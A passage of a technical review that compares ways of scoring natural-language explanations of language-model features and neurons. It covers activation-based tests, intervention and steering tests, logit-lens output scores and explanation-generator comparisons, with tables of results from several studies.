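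Explainers can also agree on a label that is true but too general. McCann found 101 features labeled "plural nouns". If three explainers all gave that label to one of these features, they would get a perfect agreement score without showing how the feature differs from the other hundred.

When Kim and colleagues pooled the three experts' labels, macro-F1 rose to 0.62, but agreement among the experts accounted for only a small part of the gain. Most of it came from replacing the classifier's labels with ones that an expert had made by hand, which added 158 correct labels across the three sessions. Majority voting on the 33 features that more than one expert had labelled added nine more.

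## Intervention experiments: predicting activation against predicting effect

Agreement among several explainers about which text activates a feature does not show what the feature does to the model's output. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes scoring by predicted activation as "entirely correlational" and notes that it may miss causal effects. To measure an effect, researchers have to change the feature while the model runs.

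### OpenAI's neuron explanations under two tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that OpenAI's method had rated highly, with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

The first test measured how well the explanations predict activation. Each explanation was treated as a claim that the neuron activates on all the words and phrases that fit it and on no others. To check whether an explanation is too broad, GPT-3.5 listed 20 phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. To check what it misses, tokens that activate the neuron were taken from a large corpus, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fit. On average, the neurons activated on about two thirds of the phrases that fit (precision 0.64), and the explanations covered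 half of the text that activated the neurons (recall 0.50). The average F1 was 0.56. Pairing the explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of 0, so the explanations do contain real information about their neurons.

Among the top explanations in this sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation, although the narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. As the "stop" example showed, random excerpts seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad. If a neuron fires only on "2000", the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" and one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts in OpenAI's test include one only about 0.5% of the time. A test that draws half its examples from each year gives the explanation a precision of 0.5.

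In some of the errors, GPT-4 had found the right topic but the wrong rule. It explained one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron activates about as strongly on "major", "enormous" and other opposites. It explained another as "days of the week", but that neuron also activates on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and stays inactive on days that don't follow "on". In most cases, though, the missed text was unrelated to the explanation and formed a separate theme, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

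Huang and colleagues test effects with interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's value on one prompt with its value on another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's value, then run the 2023 prompt with the neuron set to that value. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of 256 prompt pairs in which the answer changes as expected.

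Single neurons seldom have much influence, so the team tested groups. For common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, they built two tasks each that GPT-2 XL always solves, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming the capital of Canada. Then they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. The first ranking used the scores of GPT-4's explanations that mention the concept, the second used how closely each neuron's activation follows the concept's tokens, and the third was random.

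Using GPT-4's explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than random but still far worse than the activation ranking.

The result is weaker evidence of a gap between activation and effect than it appears, because the ranking that did best also relied on activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The researchers gave that ranking an advantage by computing it on the test's own inputs, but it still shows that a neuron's activations can indicate its causal role. GPT-4's explanations probably failed the second test partly because they described the activations badly, as the first test found. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which changing one neuron changed the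 model's answer. Even an accurate explanation of a single neuron therefore could not have passed this test, and the failure may not carry over to dictionary features.

### Steering as a test of dictionary features

Intervention scoring doesn't need a hand-built task, so Paulo and colleagues could run it on ordinary features of their Gemma 2 9B dictionary. They used 40 prompts per feature, eight from each fifth of its activation range. Each prompt ends at the first token on which the feature fires, so the amplification starts where the feature itself would start.

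The explainer receives the tokens that amplification promotes, but not the tokens that activate the feature or the strength of those activations. Its explanation therefore describes the feature's effect on the next token, and the scorer checks longer continuations for that effect.

Amplifying any feature strongly enough can make it look interpretable. Suppose amplification moves a share m of the next-token probability onto one word that was very unlikely before, and scales down the other tokens evenly. The KL divergence is then −ln(1 − m). At a divergence of 0.1, the word gets about 10% of the probability and has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in eight tokens. At a divergence of 1, it gets 63% and fills about five of the eight positions, so almost any scorer could guess the explanation.

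Paulo and colleagues compare features at equal intervention strength, which makes the comparison fair, but a high strength could still raise every score. They use two controls to check for this. The first is a dictionary of 131,072 random directions in which only the 50 most active features count on any token, about as many as in the real dictionaries. Learned features scored higher than random ones, especially under stronger interventions, so strength alone doesn't explain their scores. The effects of random features also remained uninterpretable, even in late layers. The second control shuffles the explanations among the features of a layer. Real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones, so the score depends on whether the explanation fits the feature.

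These controls show that learned directions have more concentrated effects than random ones and that the explainer can often name those effects. They don't show that a feature has the same effect at its normal strength. A random direction probably promotes unrelated tokens, so it can look uninterpretable at a strength where a learned feature makes the model repeat one word.

### The "reputation" feature and the negative correlation

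Feature 157 in layer 32 makes Gemma write words related to reputation. Its detection score is 0.6, compared with a median of 0.74 for the dictionary and 0.5 for guessing. The feature's effect is easy to describe, but its activation is hard to predict because it fires where words about reputation are likely to come next. Scorers have the same difficulty with EleutherAI's feature for female pronouns.

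Paulo and colleagues expect this difference to matter more as models improve, because an explanation based on inputs has to summarise all the computation that leads to the feature. The feature's effect may stay simple even when that computation is complicated. They also argue that anyone who wants to steer a model needs evidence that the feature causes the output.

To see whether such cases are common, they compared fuzzing scores with intervention scores for the features in layer 32 and found a slight negative correlation. On average, features that were hard to explain by their inputs were somewhat easier to explain by their effects. In early layers, there was little correlation because intervention scores were low for nearly all features. There was also little correlation in layer 41, the last layer, and they could not say why.

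The two scores belong to different explanations, and the methods that produced them differ in several ways.

| | Fuzzing | Intervention scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the explanation | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| What that model sees | 40 snippets with the active tokens marked | Ten prompts with the tokens that amplification promotes |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, base version |
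| Scorer's task | Judge whether marked words fit the explanation | Guess the explanation from generated text |

The correlation therefore supports the claim that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs, but it doesn't support claims about any single phrase. It also doesn't show whether a feature has no simple input pattern or has one that the explainer missed.

Scoring each phrase on both tests would separate these possibilities. If "words related to reputation" got a higher fuzzing score than the explanation written from the feature's activations, the first explainer would have missed something, and its low score would be weak evidence about the feature. If the phrase did no better, the input pattern would more likely be too complicated for a short description. The phrases would need to be of similar length, because the log-probability of a phrase is a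 sum over its tokens. A long description of inputs and a one-word description of an effect can therefore gain different amounts for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Puri and colleagues came closer to this design when they tested four sources of explanations. They found a reversal between faithfulness and clarity, which suggests that some of the disagreement between the two kinds of score is real.

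### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores that don't involve a written explanation, to find which features are useful for steering. Both scores start from the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its last internal vector into predictions. The result measures how much the direction promotes each token in the vocabulary, and Arad and colleagues kept the top 20 tokens.

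- The input score is the share of strongly activating text whose most active token is one of those 20. They took between 20 and 100 sentences per feature from Neuronpedia.
- The output score measures whether the feature really promotes those tokens. The model reads "In my experience," while the researchers add ten times the activation of the strongest feature on the prompt. They take the listed token that now ranks highest and record how much its probability has risen, with a small penalty if it still ranks low.

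Two features show the difference.

| | Layer 8, feature 9508 | Layer 22, feature 8827 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text after "She saw a" with moderate steering | A sentence about a teacher, with no clear link to the feature | A fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess |
| Text with strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

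Strongly steering the "primary" feature makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", often with "school". The input-based explanation "the word 'primary'" correctly describes what the feature represents. But a scorer who looked for that word in the steered text would find little sign of it, and an explainer who saw only the promoted tokens would probably call this a feature for schools. A correct input-based explanation can therefore get a low intervention score when the feature represents a word the model has already read, because steering the feature changes the words that come next.

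Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 features in total. Most features scored near zero on at least one measure, and only a few scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in the layers between scored low on both.

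Features that are high on both are probably more common than they look, because of how the input score counts matches. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on Arabic script and promotes more of it. Arabic script covers so many tokens that few of the ones activating such a feature would match a list of 20, so its input score could be low even though one phrase describes both its inputs and its effects. Features tied to a single word face a different obstacle. Text seldom repeats a word immediately, so promoting the word that a feature has just fired on usually wouldn't help predict the next token.

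Some features with high input and output scores promote a word that often accompanies the one they fire on. One fires on "contact" and makes the model write "lenses", which is further down its list of 20. Arad and colleagues measured how often such pairs of words occur together in web text. Features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly accompany their top token, whether or not their output scores were high. They conclude that even features with two high scores may be less useful for steering.

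### Selecting features by their output

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score identifies useful features by steering with each feature on 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", and counting how many of the feature's 20 tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. Without selection, the average was 0.5 to 0.6. A minimum output score of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. With a minimum of 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Within the later layers alone, selection raised the average from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so the output score does more than pick out late layers.

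These results also answer part of the objection about strong steering. For about 60% of the features, even a push ten times as strong as anything else on the prompt did not raise the probability of any listed token much above 1%. So strong steering does not make every feature produce the words that its direction seems to promote, though it can still produce other describable text, as with "primary" and "school".

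The test of steering is partly circular, since the output score and the measure of success count the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, provides a more independent check. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the intended concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and the text's score is their harmonic mean. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from two layers of Gemma 2 9B, and averaged the scores over the pairs that passed each minimum.

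| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the benchmark's published scores for sparse autoencoders, 0.191 and 0.140. The paper's own run without selection scored well above those, possibly because it sampled different instructions or because the rating model is unstable. Compared with that run, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

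ReFT-r1, a method that learns from labelled examples, scored 0.630 and 0.401 in the published results, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07 in both layers. The comparison favours the selected features because their average leaves out the concepts whose features were not selected, while the published averages cover the whole benchmark.

Arad and colleagues say that activations are poor predictors of which features steer well. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the output score, because it consists mainly of examples and the word-pair measurements. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested selection by activation more directly. Several steering methods choose the features whose activations are most closely associated with a behaviour, and this choice was suboptimal across methods and tasks. Features with directions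 close to the one a simple classifier uses to detect the behaviour tended to steer comparably well. So activation statistics may find the right region of the dictionary but not the best features in it, especially when several features split one concept.

### Whether steering reflects what a feature normally does

Steering can also push a model into internal states that no ordinary text produces, so its behaviour there may be weak evidence of the feature's usual role. The repeated "hair" is a sign of this. An output score of 0.81 means that the steered model gives a form of "hair" a probability of about 81% after "In my experience,", which would not happen in ordinary text.

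One reply is that the test, though unnatural, predicts behaviour under milder conditions. Arad and colleagues computed the output score at a single high strength but judged steering at the strength that best balanced the number of concept words against the fluency of the text. Features with high output scores also steered well.

Other tests avoid amplification. The interchange interventions on GPT-2 XL set a neuron only to values that it takes on real prompts, although a value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the new prompt. Another test switches the feature off where it is naturally active. Zero is an ordinary value for a sparse feature, and the resulting change in the output is the feature's contribution.

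Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, switched features off in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they chose 100 features whose directions promote a coherent group of tokens and tested each on the text that activates it most. They recorded the change in the logit of the feature's top token, the number the model converts into a probability. A change of 1 in the logit changes the token's odds by a factor of about 2.7. For comparison, they switched off another feature that was active on the same token but promoted no coherent group. The table gives medians for Gemma.

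| Layer | Change in logit, chosen feature | Change in logit, comparison feature | KL divergence, chosen feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Across both models, the chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, so these features affect their promoted tokens without any amplification. Even where these features are most active, removing one typically changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.4, so steering with a divergence of 1 goes well beyond a typical feature's ordinary influence.

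The size of the gap between chosen and comparison features is less reliable. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the two directions, but the amount removed also depends on the activation. They picked each text because it strongly activates the chosen feature, so the comparison feature was probably less active there. There was also no particular reason to expect the comparison feature to affect the chosen feature's top token. The table gives the size of each change but not whether it was an increase or a decrease, so it doesn't show how often a feature raises the token it seems to promote.

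A large change in a logit can have no visible effect on the text. In layer 5, the median change multiplies a token's odds by about four, which would raise a probability of one in a million to about four in a million. This helps explain how early features can pass Liu and Deng's test but have output scores near zero in the study by Arad and colleagues.

### How many features have a readable effect

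Liu and Deng also estimated how many features have a readable direct effect on the output, using only the model's and dictionary's weights. They applied the logit lens to each feature and counted its effect as readable if it met three conditions. The top ten tokens must have similar spellings, such as "http" and "https"; the model must represent them with similar vectors; and the feature's influence must be concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B met all three conditions.

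These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. None of the three measures has a natural boundary, so Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Half the features in that layer therefore pass each condition. Looser cut-offs raise the totals by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and stricter ones lower them by a factor of 2.4 to 3.

| Model | Looser: 25% of the reference layer fails each condition | As used: 50% fails | Stricter: 75% fails |
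|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |

A language model that saw only the top five tokens agreed closely with the classification (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). But it judged only features that met all three conditions or none, so its agreement is little evidence about features that met one or two.

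The pattern across layers is more stable than the totals. In Llama, the share of readable features is close to zero in the first layers and rises to more than 50% in the last. In both Gemma models it starts high, falls in the middle and rises again. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma's use of the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, which makes a feature that recognises an input word also appear to promote it. Llama has separate vectors, so its early word-recognising features show up only when compared with the input vectors. By that comparison, the share of readable features in Llama is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third.

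This also affects the input score, which measures whether the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens it seems to promote. In Llama's first layers, the score should be near zero even for features that detect single words. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma models. The division into early input features and late output features may also hold for Llama, but their input score could not detect it.

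### Effects that pass through later layers

The logit lens shows only what a feature adds directly to the final prediction, so it can miss effects that later layers produce. In Gemma's middle layers, where readable features are scarcest, Liu and Deng found that features interact most strongly with the next layer's attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Some features strongly influence which tokens a head attends to, and others cause later tokens to attend to the token where the feature is active.

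They tested this by switching such features off. The effect on the head's attention was typically 43 to 2,161 times that of switching off a comparison feature for the first kind, and 9 to 37 times for the second. The same doubt about unequal activations applies to these ratios. In the Gemma models, features without readable output tokens tend to have stronger attention scores than features with them. A feature that promotes no coherent words may therefore still have a useful function.

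Intervention scoring runs the whole model, so it includes effects through later layers, but an explanation can score well only if the effect shows up as a common theme within eight tokens. If a feature makes the model look up the last person mentioned, amplifying it would promote "Alice" after one prompt and "Smith" after another. The explainer might call this "names", but the outputs of a feature that also retrieves numbers or places would have no common theme. Low intervention scores in early layers could therefore mean either that the features have little effect or that their effects vary too much with context for a short phrase to describe.

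Another test would cover a feature's effects through every layer without requiring anyone to name them. Researchers could replace the feature's true activations with ones predicted by a person or a language model, then measure how much worse the model performs. If the predictions captured what matters about the feature, the model should perform almost as well as before. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* reports that an attempt at this in 2025 had mostly negative results. A failure on this test could come from small errors on common text as well as from a wrong explanation. A simulator that wrongly predicts activity on one token in 1,000 barely lowers a detection score. But if the feature fires on only one token in 100,000, that simulator would switch it on in about 100 wrong places for every right one.

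## Head-to-head comparisons of explanation generators

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) scored every description with both an input-based test and an output-based test. They compared several methods of writing descriptions, using features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

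### Where the descriptions come from

GPT-4o mini wrote nearly all the descriptions, so the methods differ mainly in the evidence it received.

- MaxAct, the usual method, shows the explainer sentences that strongly activate the feature. Most of these descriptions came from Neuronpedia. The team regenerated 1,080 of them as a check, and the new ones passed the input test about as often (48% against 46%).
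- MaxAct++ generates several descriptions from activating text and keeps the one with the best simulation score. These came from Choi and colleagues (2024), whose neuron descriptions Puri and colleagues also examined, and they cover only the Llama Instruct neurons.
- VocabProj uses no text. It applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and gives the explainer the 50 tokens the direction promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most.
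- TokenChange fixes the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random snippets of 32 tokens. It averages the change in each token's logit over all positions and gives the explainer the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every neuron in Gemma 2 2B also takes about 140 times less computation with VocabProj than with MaxAct, and about 390 times less with TokenChange. These estimates assume that MaxAct searches only 25,000 short passages, and a larger corpus would widen the gap.

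The team also combined the methods into ensembles. A raw ensemble puts the evidence from several methods into one prompt, from which the explainer writes a single description. A concatenated ensemble joins the finished descriptions end to end. Asking a language model to summarise the separate descriptions gave worse results than either.

### What the two tests reward

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should be unrelated to it. The researchers run all ten through the model under study and record the feature's highest activation in each. The description passes if the average is higher for the activating sentences than for the neutral ones.

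This standard is lenient. The "stop" feature, for example, fires on the word only after "don't" or "won't". If each sentence written from the overly broad description "the word stop" has a one-in-ten chance of activating the feature, and unrelated sentences never do, the description passes 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), because one activating sentence out of five is enough. With a three-in-ten chance, it would pass 83% of the time. The overly narrow "stop after don't" always passes, because the test doesn't check what a description leaves out.

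The score for guessing also depends on the kind of feature. If the description is wrong, a rare feature will probably stay at zero on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure. A neuron almost always has some activation, so one of the two averages will be higher and a useless description passes about half the time. The test therefore can't show that neurons are easier to explain than dictionary features, even though MaxAct passes for 85.6% of Llama's neurons and 56.6% of Gemma's residual features.

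For the output test, the model continues three openings, such as "I think" and "We", by up to 25 tokens while the researchers hold the feature at a fixed value. They repeat this with four values, two of them negative, which gives 12 texts. Each value is chosen to change the model's next-token predictions by a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. The researchers produce two more sets of 12 texts in the same way, one for each of two random features. A judge model then reads the description and picks the set that fits it best, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The judge is Gemini 1.5 Pro in the first version of the paper and GPT-4o mini in the later version.

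Comparing with random features is as easy as a detection test with random negatives. The explanation "politics" would usually be enough to identify the text from a feature that promotes only senators' names, because two random features seldom promote anything political. Text from a neighbouring feature would make the test harder. Some of the text is also uninformative. For a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", positive values produced passages about epidemics and a migration crisis, but negative values produced remarks about films, prices and software.

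### Where the ranking reverses

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that pass each test. The residual stream is the running vector that a model passes from layer to layer, and the MLP is the part of each layer that contains its neurons. The 95% intervals extend about one to three points either side of each percentage.

| Features | Input: MaxAct | Input: VocabProj | Input: TokenChange | Output: MaxAct | Output: VocabProj | Output: TokenChange |
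|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
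| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

For Gemma's residual features and Llama's neurons, MaxAct is best on the input test and worst on the output test, by more than the intervals can explain. The gaps on the output test are larger than they look because a judge guessing at random would pass a third of the time. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses at random, the share it recognises is (3s − 1)/2, where s is the score. That share is 24% with MaxAct and 35% with VocabProj for Gemma's residual features, and 5% and 19% for Llama's neurons.

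Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that, for all models and feature types, MaxAct does better on the input test and output-based methods do better on the output test. Their figures support only the first claim. MaxAct clearly leads on the input test in all seven rows. On the output test, TokenChange clearly beats MaxAct in three rows, and the intervals overlap in the other four. VocabProj is clearly ahead of MaxAct in two rows and clearly behind for Llama's residual features, where MaxAct scores 71.8 and VocabProj 64.2. So activating text is reliably better evidence for what triggers a feature, but evidence from outputs is only sometimes better for describing the feature's effect.

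The input and output tests also give very different results for Llama's residual features. MaxAct's descriptions have their highest pass rate on the output test and their lowest on the input test in this row. Many of these descriptions were good enough to identify steered text but did not help Gemini write a sentence that activated the feature.

MaxAct++ optimises one score by selecting explanations according to their simulation score. For Llama's neurons, this raised the input result from 85.6 to 89.8, the highest in the study. The output result rose from 36.9 to 39.0, which was within the intervals and well below VocabProj's 45.8.

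VocabProj was tuned on the input test, which is the test it does worse on. The version used was the best of four on that test, but only by a small margin. A version chosen on the output test might have done better on the output test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had six graduate students rate descriptions of 100 Gemma features on how well they matched the activating text and the feature's effect. MaxAct beat VocabProj on activating text, and VocabProj won on effects, but by less than in the automatic test. MaxAct may have had an advantage on activating text because its descriptions came from the same data the students saw. In a separate check, three students did the judge's task on 100 features, and the judge model outperformed them. Steered text is therefore hard for people to interpret, which makes human ratings a weak standard for output-based scores.

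### Combining evidence from inputs and outputs

The ensembles of all three methods usually beat the single methods, but the best way to combine the evidence depends on the test.

| Features | Input: best single | Input: raw | Input: concatenated | Output: best single | Output: raw | Output: concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 56.6 | 66.6 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
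| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 55.7 | 31.6 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual | 30.3 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 89.8 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 45.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

The raw ensemble scores higher than the concatenated one on the input test in every row, but lower on the output test. For the neurons, neither ensemble beats the best single method, which is MaxAct++ on the input test and VocabProj on the output test.

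The concatenated description of a Gemma MLP feature includes the full MaxAct description, but it passes the input test only 31.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the MaxAct description alone. This is probably because Gemini writes only five activating sentences. If it spreads them over the three concatenated descriptions, only one or two will be about the text that triggers the feature, and the rest will be about what the feature promotes. An input test can therefore lower a description's score for correctly stating the feature's effect.

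Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a different reason, that longer descriptions help on the input test and concise ones on the output test. This explanation doesn't fit their instructions well, since the raw ensemble's prompt asks for one or two sentences and the concatenated version is three descriptions long.

They also propose the low-compute methods as substitutes for MaxAct. For Gemma's residual features, a raw ensemble of VocabProj and TokenChange scores 53.1 on the input test, 3.5 points below MaxAct, and 63.0 on the output test, well above MaxAct. But for Gemma's MLP features, the same ensemble scores 24.3 on the input test, while MaxAct scores 50.4. The substitution is reasonable only for some dictionaries, or when the description is meant for steering.

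### How the two descriptions of a feature relate

To see why combining evidence helps, the researchers compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand.

| Relation | Share | MaxAct description, shortened | VocabProj description, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, particularly horror, drama and fantasy | Dramatic, horror and suspenseful narratives |
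| Composition: each covers a different aspect, and together they say more | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction: the promoted tokens express a broader concept | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different: no clear relation | 13% | Notable locations, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

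The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* illustrates composition with a feature that activates most strongly on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes tokens including "week", "day" and "year". It apparently helps the model write phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day". A description based on either set of words would be correct, but someone who steered with the feature to get more political text would mostly get words about time.

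These shares are based only on descriptions that passed both tests. A feature whose input and output descriptions have nothing in common is less likely to meet that condition, so 13% probably understates how often this happens. With 100 features, the shares are also uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way.

### Describing features that never fire

Every score that needs activating contexts excludes features that never fire on the corpus. VocabProj and TokenChange can still describe these features, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the descriptions to look for text that would activate them.

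The researchers took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features that Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the descriptions, and the researchers built about 1,450 more prompts by stringing together tokens that the two methods had identified. At least one prompt activated 491 of the residual features (62%, according to the paper) and 85 of the MLP features (9.1%). VocabProj described one of these features as being about gaming, players and game mechanics. A prompt about player choices and branching narratives activated it, and steering with it made the model write about games.

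That example is not typical, because only 70 of the 576 revived features responded to a sentence Gemini had written. Another 423 responded to just the beginning-of-text marker and a single token, and the rest to longer strings of assorted tokens. Such prompts rarely occur in practice, so the experiment shows that many "dead" features can fire, but not that they do anything when the model processes ordinary text. The researchers describe no control with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so it is unclear how much the descriptions contributed.

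### Language models and people as explainers

The ranking of explainers can also change between two input-based scores. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written by people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The table gives median scores.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
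| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Llama 70B has the highest median score on fuzzing, Claude on detection, and human explainers on embedding and simulation. The leads on fuzzing, detection and embedding are only 0.01, while the interquartile range of each explainer's scores on those tests is 0.16 to 0.23 wide. A random Llama 70B explanation would have a higher fuzzing score than a random Claude explanation about 52% of the time, assuming roughly normal scores. The human medians also come from only 100 features, which gives them a standard error of nearly 0.02. The three 0.01 leads are therefore effectively ties, and a new sample could easily produce different winners.

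Two differences are large enough to matter. Llama 8B scores 0.03 to 0.06 below the larger models on every method, and human explanations score 0.06 above Claude's on simulation. The interquartile ranges for simulation meet only at 0.32 (0.32 to 0.39 for people, 0.28 to 0.32 for Claude). All the simulation figures come from 100 features. The ranges are suspiciously narrow, since individual features discussed in the same paper score from 0.04 to 0.73. They may describe the uncertainty of the median rather than the spread between features, but the human lead would still be larger than that uncertainty.

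The human lead may have arisen because people were better at naming the active word, which matters more in simulation than in the other tasks. The choice of settings may also have contributed. Paulo and colleagues developed the pipeline with Llama 70B and compared settings by fuzzing, detection and embedding scores, so Llama's explanations had some advantage on those three scores. They acknowledge that Claude might have done better with prompts optimised for it.

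Those settings matter about as much as the choice between the best explainers. Llama 70B's median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.76 when it was shown 40 examples of a feature's activity instead of 10, a gain three times its lead over Claude. Asking it to reason step by step left its fuzzing score at 0.76 and lowered its embedding score from 0.68 to 0.65. Choosing the best explainer from a table like this would mostly reflect differences in prompting and sampling.

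### Agents that revise their explanations

The explainers so far write a description once, while more recent systems test the description and rewrite it if it fails. *From Input to Output* introduced one such system, DAFI, an agent that keeps three hypotheses about each feature. The first describes what activates the feature, the second describes what it promotes, and the third, the functional hypothesis, explains how the two are connected. In the paper's example, a feature fires on words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely", and the functional hypothesis is that it moves the model from cats towards affectionate language. Keeping the hypotheses separate avoids the problem with concatenated descriptions, because statements about outputs are never used in the input test.

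DAFI's input score is also stricter than the test in the earlier comparison. A language model writes prompts that fit the hypothesis, and boundary prompts that are close in meaning but fall outside it. Coverage is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, boundary rejection is the share of boundary prompts that don't, and the score is their harmonic mean. For the "stop" feature, "the word stop" would have a coverage of about 0.1, on the earlier assumption, and a boundary rejection near 1, so it would score 0.18. "Stop after don't" would have full coverage, but if three in ten boundary prompts contained "won't stop", its boundary rejection would be 0.7 and its score 0.82. Descriptions that are too broad lower coverage, and those that are too narrow lower boundary rejection. However, the activation threshold for firing is recomputed for each hypothesis, so two hypotheses about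 the same feature may be scored with different thresholds.

The output score uses changes in next-token logits instead of generated text. It is the share of the total logit increase that comes from tokens matching the hypothesis, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens that the hypothesis wrongly covers. Suppose steering raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "nap" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1.5. "Affectionate words" matches "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6 = 0.83. "Words for an animal's character" also matches "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6 = 0.58. The three-way choice in the earlier output test would hardly distinguish these two descriptions.

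The paper compares DAFI with TokenChange, SAGE (an agent by Han and colleagues that refines input descriptions) and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent.

| Method | Feedback during writing | Input score | Output score | Functional score (1–5) | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenChange | None | – | 27.8 | – | 4,840 |
| SAGE | The feature's activations | 78.3 | – | – | 796,000 |
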